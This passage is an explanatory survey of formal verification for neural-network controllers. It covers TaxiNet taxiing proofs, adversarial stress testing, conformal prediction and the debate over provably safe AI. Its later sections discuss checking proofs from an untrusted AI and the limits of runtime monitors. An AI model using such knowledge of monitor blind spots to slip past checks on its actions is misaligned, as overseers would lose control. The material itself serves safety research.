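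Suppose, for example, that the two-unit network raises an alarm when *y* is at least 1. The inputs are *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0, so *y* = 1.6 and the alarm sounds. Each input can then change by up to 0.5. If *x*₁ stays at 0.8, both units remain active and *y* = (0.8 + *x*₂) + (0.8 − *x*₂) = 1.6 for every allowed value of *x*₂. If *x*₂ stays at 0 and *x*₁ falls to 0.3, *y* drops to 0.6 and the alarm stops. So *x*₁ alone is a minimal explanation of the alarm.

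VeriX, a method from 2023, builds such explanations for images using a verifier. In the simplest version, the program starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the label still can't change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. The verifier runs once per pixel, and the order in which the program tries the pixels affects the resulting explanation.

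Freeing many pixels at once would be faster, but checking each pixel separately doesn't justify it, because two pixels that don't matter individually may change the result together. FAME uses linear bounds to add up the most that the pixels in a group could contribute to a wrong label. If the total is too small to change the result, the program can free the whole group. Boumazouza and colleagues used this to produce the first explanations of their kind for a residual network, a common type of deep network, on CIFAR-10. Because the bounds are loose, the explanations may include pixels that an exact method would have freed.

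These explanations establish less than a radiologist would want to know. If *ε* is small, the freed pixels of a corner marker can only become slightly darker or lighter, so the explanation could leave out the marker even though the classifier depends on it. Letting the pixels take any value would solve this, but the proofs would be much harder, and many of the images they cover would look like nothing a scanner produces. An image can also have several minimal explanations, and the marker may appear in only some of them.

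### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Most verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers because exact fractions are too slow. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence in the results without guaranteeing them. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to construct adversarial examples for images that a verifier had certified as robust.

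The competitions regularly uncover wrong answers. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had one case in which its result was incorrect or it lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such cases, and Agate, a newcomer, had 955. Agate's developer traced part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so many of its cases were probably not false proofs.

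Rounding can even make it unclear which answer is correct. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. When they accepted violations within a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong answers from SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling, rose from 55 to 437. For 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and recalculated the output with fixed software.

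Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. But if a tool wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, the mistake may go unnoticed until another tool finds one. Some benchmarks therefore contain tasks with known answers. One encodes logic puzzles as networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness, and another hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It had no incorrect results, but passing these tests can't show that any verifier is free of bugs.

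A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the two-unit network, the proof would list the three cases and the arithmetic for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that each sum is correct, regardless of how the verifier found them. A bug in the verifier could still waste time, but a correct checker would reject any false proof it produced. Katz and colleagues proposed this in 2017, and several groups have since built tools that do it. The competition's organisers still consider requiring such proofs a long-term goal.

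Even a proof checked with exact arithmetic applies only to the network as a mathematical function. The drone's computer rounds its results at almost every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could fail in flight. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stronger property, with a margin larger than the worst rounding error on that computer.

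## The TaxiNet aircraft that steers by camera

ACAS Xu receives its distances and angles as numbers, but TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, has to estimate them from pictures. It keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A simple hand-written rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

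TaxiNet's task is among the easiest for a camera-driven system, because the aircraft rolls slowly, nothing else moves, and the system has to estimate only two numbers. Researchers have therefore used TaxiNet to try out many ways of checking a whole camera-driven system, mostly in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a version of TaxiNet small enough for a verifier to analyse quickly. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, converted the rest to greyscale and divided it into 128 boxes. The average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box became one pixel of a new image, 8 pixels high and 16 wide, in which the white runway markings still stand out. They then shifted the brightness so that the average was always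 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which helps the network cope with different light. The network has 32 ReLU units, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

### One second of taxiing

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the aircraft's movement with two equations. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.)

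new *p* = *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin *θ*

new *θ* = *θ* + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan *φ*

Here *p* is the distance from the centreline in metres, *θ* is the heading error and *φ* is the steering angle. The speed *v* is 5 metres per second, the distance *L* between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and Δ*t* is the time step. The second equation gives the change in heading in radians. The steering rule, with both angles in degrees, is

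*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

If right counts as positive, the minus signs make the aircraft steer left when it is too far right or pointing right. The rule uses the network's estimates of *p* and *θ* because the true values are unknown. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the aircraft moves in steps of 0.05 seconds, and the steering angle changes once per second.

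Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres right of the centreline and points 2° to the right. If the network estimates both correctly, the steering angle is −0.74 × 3 − 0.44 × 2 = −3.10°. In the first step, the aircraft moves another 5 × 0.05 × sin 2° = 0.009 metres to the right. Its heading changes by 0.05 × tan(−3.10°) = −0.0027 radians, or −0.155°. Now suppose the network estimates 2 metres instead of 3.

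| | Correct estimate | Estimate wrong by one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Reported position | 3 m | 2 m |
| Steering angle | −3.10° | −2.36° |
| Heading after 0.05 seconds | 1.845° | 1.882° |
| Heading after 1 second | −1.10° | −0.36° |
| True position after 1 second | 3.05 m | 3.08 m |

The network's error adds 3 centimetres to the aircraft's distance from the centreline. If the network always reports a position one metre too far left, the aircraft settles one metre right of the centreline, where the reported position is zero. This is harmless, because the runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline. The dangerous errors are those that vary with the aircraft's position, because they can push it further and further out. An average error measured on separate images doesn't distinguish these from constant errors, so the analysis has to cover the closed loop of network, controller and aircraft.

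### No formula for the images

A verifier needs a precise set of inputs. A range of positions and headings is easy to specify, but the small network takes 128 pixel values. Katz and colleagues point out that specifying its inputs would mean defining every image that looks like a runway. Letting each pixel take any value between 0 and 1 would include all those images, but also random static, for which the network might output anything. Robustness certificates around recorded images are too narrow to cover a skid mark or a change in the light.

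The camera's image can be written as a formula if the scene is simple enough. In *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), a network lands an aircraft on a runway made of two lines, and every pixel is either black or white. The camera is modelled as a pinhole, so a point's distance from the middle of the picture is proportional to its sideways distance divided by its distance ahead. ReLU networks can't do this division exactly, so the researchers describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines fall in the picture. They can then write the rest of the camera as a network with hand-set weights, join it to the controller and give the combination to a verifier.

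Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticise learned models of the camera for being tested only on samples. Their own formula is exact only for a world without shadows, puddles or tyre marks, so measurements are also needed to show whether it matches a real camera.

### Searching the simulator for failures

One way round the problem is to look for failures by running the whole system in a simulator that produces the images. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) used this approach on Boeing's network, with the VerifAI toolkit. Boeing did not say which images it had used for training, so the testers at Berkeley didn't know in advance where the gaps in the training data were. They varied the starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain.

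Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some runs started up to 8 metres away, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within that limit and then had to stay there until the end of the 30-second run. In about 4,000 random runs, it succeeded 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the researchers repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always succeeded, so the network's estimates caused the failures rather than the steering rule.

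The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and where a crossing runway interrupted the markings. Surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Like the marker swap in the COVID-19 study, this experiment changed the suspected cause directly.

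Retraining on images from a wide range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%. A training set with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway raised it to 86%, and only 0.5% of runs left the runway, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres at the intersection. Fixing one failure can evidently cause others. The 86% network did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway, and adding intersection images to the first retraining set and continuing to train lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

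Random runs can also be used to estimate how often the system fails. In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) use a formula for how many runs are needed. A probability can be estimated to within *ε*, with confidence 1 − *β*, from ln(2/*β*)/(2*ε*²) independent runs. For an accuracy of 10 percentage points and 99.9% confidence, this gives 381 runs, which took them two hours. They started the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline, added noise to every image, and required at least a 90% chance that the aircraft would be within 1 metre of the centreline after rolling 100 metres. It did not meet this requirement, and they estimated that the limit would have to be 1.9 metres for it to do so.

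The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, so sampling works for systems that no verifier can handle. But greater precision requires many more runs, and an estimate accurate to within 0.1 percentage points would take 3.8 million.

Finding rare failures requires a more directed search. Julian and colleagues first ran 400 random simulations of their small network, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. Once per second, a verifier calculates which small changes to the 128 pixels would turn the aircraft most. The learning program only has to choose the size of the changes and which way to push the aircraft, which is much easier than choosing a change for each of the 128 pixels.

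The search found no failure when it could change each pixel by up to 0.027. At 0.028, about seven levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it steered the aircraft off the edge in 26 steps. At 0.035, turning the aircraft right and then sharply left sent it off the edge, but pushing steadily to one side did not. Random changes of the same size never moved it more than 5 metres from the centreline.

The successful sequences also showed that the network was easiest to fool as the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed in a gap. Engineers can use that finding, but the absence of failures at 0.027 does not guarantee that none are possible, because an attack can miss failures that exist.

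### Proving safety with generated images

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates images of the runway. This network is a perception surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the sensor and the scene to make a proof possible. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from a set of reference images. The reference images were 10,000 simulated images from X-Plane, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels.

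The generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Its output goes straight into the small TaxiNet network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, each with a simple range, so an ordinary verifier can bound its output.

The proof works as follows:

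1. Divide all positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use the verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce, for any position and heading in the cell and any values of the two extra numbers.
3. Apply the equations of motion to these extremes to find every cell that the aircraft might enter next.
4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edge as failures. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

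An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway. A marked cell is inconclusive, because step 3 overestimates where the aircraft can go. For example, suppose a cell covers positions from 3.0 to 3.2 metres and headings from 2.0° to 2.5°, and the steering angle can be anything from −4° to −2°. One second later, the heading is between −2.0° and 0.5°. The range of headings is now five times as wide, and the analysis has to treat every combination of position and heading in the new ranges as possible.

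Despite this, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if the heading error is reasonably small. In the inconclusive cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no room to turn back. They also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

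These results hold for every image that the generator can draw. To measure how well its images cover the real ones, the researchers used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences, so turning one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1. The recall metric is the share of training images within a chosen distance of some generated image. Using this metric, the researchers found that another generator they had trained drew only the gaps between centreline dashes, so a proof with it would not have covered much of what the camera records.

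But recall measured on the training images doesn't cover conditions missing from those images. They all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The shadows and the intersection that made Boeing's network fail could therefore make this one fail too, without contradicting the proof.

### A table of error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed Boeing's full network, which has 24 layers. They didn't model images at all. Instead, they ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes, after dividing positions into five ranges and headings into three. For headings, the rates were:

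| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These rates replace the camera and the network. They form a Markov chain together with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. In a Markov chain, the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A program can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

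When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network has an 84.2% chance of classifying its position correctly and a 30.4% chance of classifying its heading as left. If both happen, the controller turns right, and the aircraft ends up right of the centreline and pointing right. On the next image, the network has a 33.9% chance of classifying the position as central and a 10.7% chance of classifying the heading as left. If both happen, the controller turns right again, which counts in the model as turning too far. The probability of this sequence is 0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107, or 0.9%. Other sequences bring the total after two moves to about 1%.

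The researchers also added a runtime guard, a monitor that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that had always come with an error of more than 1 metre or 5°. The guard rejects any image that produces one of these patterns, and the system then takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, the system switches to a safe state. The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On those, the network reported the correct heading range 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the chance of turning too far within two moves fell to about 0.4%.

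This method can handle a network of any size because it uses only the error counts. But all its results depend on the assumption that errors are independent and occur at fixed rates. In the model, the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. If a shadow caused the first rejection, it will probably still be there for the second, so the true chance could be far higher. The same applies to two wrong headings in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change.

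Small samples are another problem. None of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway led the network to report a position on the right, so the model assigns that mistake a probability of zero. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the overall result, but the program became too slow beyond four time steps, and they left out mistakes that never occurred in the data.

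### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how wrong the perception system may be in each situation. In Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, it is a function *M* that assigns to each true state *x* a set of acceptable estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions over a set *R* of safe states:

- **Conformance.** In every state in *R* and every permitted environment, the system's estimate belongs to *M*(*x*).
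- **Correctness.** If the controller receives any estimate in *M*(*x*), the next state is still in *R*.

A contract for TaxiNet might require the reported position to always be within a metre of the true position, and the reported heading within 2° of the true heading. Engineers could then prove correctness from the steering rule and the equations of motion, without referring to any image. Conformance involves the camera, and researchers can only check it on data. The division is still useful because it gives the people who train the network an exact target.

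Miao and colleagues also use contracts while the system is running. The car's true state is unknown at that point, so they reverse the contract. A program takes the estimated state and calculates which true states could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. They tested this in simulation on 45 scenarios in which a camera-based cruise control had violated its safety requirements. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance, meaning that the calculated set did not contain the true state.

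### What conformal prediction promises

Conformal prediction quantifies conformance for any network, however opaque. Suppose engineers have 99 images with known positions. They record the network's error on each one and sort the errors by size. The error on a new image is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. In general, with *N* calibration images and a permitted miss rate *α*, the bound is the error at rank (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

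The only condition is that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Images drawn independently from the same conditions are exchangeable, but a foggy image is not exchangeable with calibration images taken in sunshine.

The 95% guarantee also holds only on average over all the images that might come up, so the bound could still fail on every image with a difficult shadow.

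It also does not cover a whole journey. Over 16 images, a 5% miss rate for each guarantees only a 20% chance of no misses, since the misses could all fall on different journeys. Guaranteeing 95% this way requires a miss rate of 0.05/16, or about 0.3%, for each image, which takes at least 319 calibration images and gives a much looser bound. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on entire journeys instead, using the largest error in each one. They also set separate bounds for different regions of the state space, because perception is often worse in some states than in others. Then they calculate everywhere the vehicle could go if the errors stay within the bounds. The result holds with a stated probability over randomly drawn starting points and perception errors,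 so it does not guarantee safety from any particular starting point.

The closed loop causes a further difficulty. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a taxiing task with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Their perception network outputs a set of possible states, and a "shield" permits only actions that would be safe in every one of them. But the shield changes how the robot moves, and therefore which images it sees. The calibration images were collected without the shield, so the 95% guarantee no longer strictly applies. The researchers suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not yet shown that this restores the guarantee.

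They also found that a higher confidence level makes the sets of possible states larger, so the robot more often gets stuck because no action is safe in every state. At 95% confidence, the shielded robot completed more runs than one without conformal prediction. At 99% and above, it left the taxiway less often but completed fewer runs because it kept getting stuck.

### Emergency braking

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues applied the surrogate method to a harder task. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and a network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image generated by the driving simulator CARLA. A second network uses that estimate and the car's true speed to set the brakes 20 times per second. To check whether the car stops in time from every distance up to 60 metres and every speed up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the researchers divided these combinations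 into 10,000 cells.

An earlier verifier, by Feiyang Cai and colleagues, had left 38% of the cells unresolved for greyscale images. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them using the same GAN as a surrogate. They also analysed a colour version using their own surrogate.

| | Proved safe | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
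| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

A resolved cell can therefore be unsafe. For greyscale images, the researchers proved 65% of the cells safe and falsified the other 35% by finding at least one case in each where the car hits the obstacle. For colour images, they proved 47% safe, falsified 35% and left 18% open, mostly because they had not yet analysed those cells.

The falsified share is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the falsified cells must be ones where the car could not stop in time even with perfect perception. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed of *v* it needs about *v*²/15.9 metres to stop, or 57 metres at 30 metres per second. By this formula, 31.5% of all combinations of distance and speed leave too little room to stop.

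Almost all the progress was in proving cells safe. The earlier verifier had already falsified all but one of the 3,464 unsafe greyscale cells. Much of the gain came from also reasoning backwards from a collision. When the verifier works forwards from a starting cell, the range of possible states grows with every step, until it may include a collision that can't really happen. The new procedure stops partway and calculates which states could lead to a collision from there. If none of them lies within the forward range, the cell is safe. This check proved 3,774 of the 6,536 safe greyscale cells.

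The greyscale proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. The original colour system used a type of network that is hard to verify, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler one. In ten hours, their procedure could verify 120 cells with the simpler network, but only 10 with one of the original type and size. However, the simpler network's estimates were off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 centimetres for the larger one.

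### How closely the surrogate matches the camera

Each of these proofs shows that the system is safe for every image the surrogate can generate. If a real camera records an image that the surrogate can't generate, the network may respond in a way the proof doesn't cover. Conversely, the collision in a falsified cell may result from a generated image that no camera would record.

Akinwande and colleagues compared several surrogates with test images from the simulators. One of their measures is structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. The GAN in the fully resolved greyscale benchmark scored only 0.449. It gets the average brightness about right but loses the structure of the scene. Their colour surrogate scored 0.823, so the unfinished proof is about much better images than the finished one. (The GAN's training images are not public, so some of the mismatch may come from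 different simulator settings.)

The colour surrogate also makes clear which conditions a proof covers. Its one extra input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so an engineer can see that the proof allows for different sun heights but not for rain. A GAN's extra inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which lighting conditions a proof based on one covers.

For TaxiNet, Katz and colleagues' generator did better, with a structural similarity of 0.849 and a typical error of 0.041 per pixel. But the stress test steered the aircraft off the edge with a smaller change, 0.028 per pixel. The comparison is a little unfair to the generator, because Akinwande and colleagues held its two extra inputs at zero, when other values might have produced a closer match, and because the stress test chose the most harmful change at every moment. Still, it shows that the generated images are not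 close enough, judged by pixel differences alone, to rule out a failure.

The proof holds as long as the network's steering angle for each real image lies within the range the verifier calculated for that cell, even if the images don't match. Engineers could test this by driving a real aircraft along real runways and recording how often the angle misses the range. If it never did in 10,000 independent images, the 3/*n* rule would put the miss rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. At one image per second, that still allows a miss every 56 minutes on average. A single miss would hardly move the aircraft, but a shadow that stays in view could cause misses in many consecutive images.

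## The proposal to prove AI systems safe in the physical world

The proofs for TaxiNet and the braking car each cover one small network and one manoeuvre. Some prominent AI researchers want developers to give similar guarantees for much more powerful systems, including ones that control laboratories or power grids. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in such systems, because testers may miss dangerous inputs. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

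### Accepting a proof from an untrusted system

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets out an earlier version of the idea. People would let an AI they don't trust search for a proof of safety, then check the proof with a simple program, much as a separate checker can confirm a neural-network verifier's output. This builds on proof-carrying code, the subject of George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical machines. A drone could fly, or a DNA synthesiser run, only after secure hardware had checked a proof of safety.

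The proposal's advocates don't expect the programs in these machines to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a method and then rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code is correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which researchers automatically extracted Python code from a network that had learned to add, then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. This worked because addition has an exact definition to check the code against. Code extracted from a network that detects pedestrians couldn't be checked this way, because "pedestrian" has no exact definition.

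Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, would keep the opaque network and check the actions it proposes, which doesn't require knowing why it proposed them. The check needs three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the action meets the specification according to the model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

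### A car approaching an obstacle

One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and its world model covers the car's other components, other road users, the weather and more. A much simpler case shows how the components fit together. Suppose an opaque network chooses a car's speed as it approaches a stationary obstacle. The world model might make three claims:

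- Full braking slows the car by at least 5 metres per second every second.
- The brakes take effect within half a second.
- The reported distance to the obstacle is wrong by at most 2 metres.

The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. At a speed of *v*, the car travels up to 0.5*v* metres before the brakes take effect and up to *v*²/10 metres while braking. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it needs up to 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop. The verifier can therefore prove that 15 metres per second is safe whenever the reported distance is at least 32 metres. If the network proposes 20 metres per second when the obstacle is reported at 40 metres, the car might need 50 metres to stop, so the verifier rejects the proposal and a simple backup controller takes over.

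### Degrees of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | A low level | A middle level | The highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
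| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks define some terms | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where the testers know how much they have left untested when they stop. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and includes ordinary formal proofs.

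One system can combine different levels on this scale. The TaxiNet proof that used generated images has a verifier at level 9 but a camera model at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model sensors at level 5 and social phenomena less rigorously. A level 5 model may be feasible for a sensor's electronics, but it can't work for a camera's view of a street, because what the pixels mean depends on what is in the street.

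### Proofs about models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

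Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) is the most detailed reply. Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

This is a good answer for quantities like braking. The car's model doesn't need the exact grip of each road, only a lower limit that engineers can measure and then reduce for caution. But a cautious limit also restricts the car's speed on roads with better grip. On ice, the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, and from 15 metres per second it would then need almost 64 metres to stop. If the model has to cover ice, the verifier can allow only 10 metres per second with an obstacle reported at 32 metres, even on a dry road.

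Dalrymple and colleagues also consider a model that is occasionally wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved in the model holds over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Suppose the car's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, and the car takes 20 steps per second, or 72,000 per hour. The specification is then guaranteed to hold for an hour with a probability of only 93%. To guarantee less than one failure in a billion hours, *ε* would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which road testing could not establish.

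In biology, the proponents respond to Dickson by proposing to prove a weaker claim. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would mean simulating a human body for years, when a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise says the required biology is something like a thousand years of progress away. Ammann replies that it is enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, a test that would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would have the synthesiser accept only sequences from an approved list. His version is by far the easiest to prove, but a safety board would have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof would not establish whether the board decided correctly.

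### What the sensors report

Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the present state of the world well enough to apply a precise model. He cites a Google project that took years to map about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a model that works with ranges doesn't need complete measurements. She is right about the car, since the verifier only needs to know the distance to within 2 metres.

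Perception raises a more serious problem than missing detail. If a car's perception system reports a clear road, the verifier can prove what follows from that report, but it can't prove that the road is clear. Omohundro argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience. Other commenters dispute this, but even complete laws wouldn't solve the perception problem, because they describe how things will move given where they are, and the car still has to detect where they are. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics leaves such facts to observation.

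Conservative modelling is of little use here. The only model of a camera that is certain to be true allows the camera to miss anything at any time, and under that model the only speed that can be proved safe is zero. A useful model has to limit the camera's errors, as the 2-metre claim does. This limit is the conformance condition of a perception contract, and the evidence for it comes from data.

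The proponents' other defence is a safe fallback. In one design that Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that a simpler backup could still rescue the system if it took over, not that the main controller is safe. The verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead, which makes both the modelling and the proof much easier. A runtime monitor also compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to the backup if they differ.

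In the car example, a monitor is better at detecting ice than a missed pedestrian. It can detect weak braking the first time the driver or the software brakes, perhaps well before any obstacle appears. But if the camera misses a pedestrian, its data still match the model's predictions. A backup that uses the same camera will miss the pedestrian too. Radar might detect the pedestrian, provided it doesn't fail in the same situations.

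One critic, commenting on Ammann's post, went too far in writing that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. But the car's safety then depends on how well the monitor can detect false assumptions.

### AI help with models and proofs

Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier to find, but doubts that it will help much with models and measurements before superintelligence arrives, which would be too late. Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and progress has since exceeded that forecast. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI coding agents could make verified software affordable at scale. Even Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work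 on AI safety.

The modelling problem also arises in software. A reader of Dickson's post pointed out that proving a program resists attack is much easier than proving it will never harm another system. The second proof would need a description of every system the program could damage, including flaws in those systems that nobody has discovered.

Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models for people to check. That could save a lot of labour, but it doesn't replace measurement. If an AI drafted many models of a wet road, someone would still have to test brakes on wet roads to find out which models are accurate.

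Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the particular machine they are buying, which may have a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a system, but admits that these depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspection. This would be a burden, but aircraft and nuclear plants already undergo regular inspections.

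Some of the disagreement is about how much the proponents promise. Dickson says they hope for a failure rate of zero. That is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, whose subtitle calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", but not of Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept limits on the probability of failure. Ammann says the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, it is poorly suited to a street full of pedestrians, although she also lists autonomous vehicles among the present or near-future applications.

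The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. When Ammann wrote her reply, part of the programme paid researchers to create a modelling language that can express several kinds of uncertainty. The critic who dismissed monitoring also called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the paper appeared, and expected the agency's projects to test the approach.

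### Assumptions that papers leave out

Anyone who publishes a guarantee that depends on assumptions should state those assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and monitoring of systems that combine software with physical machinery.

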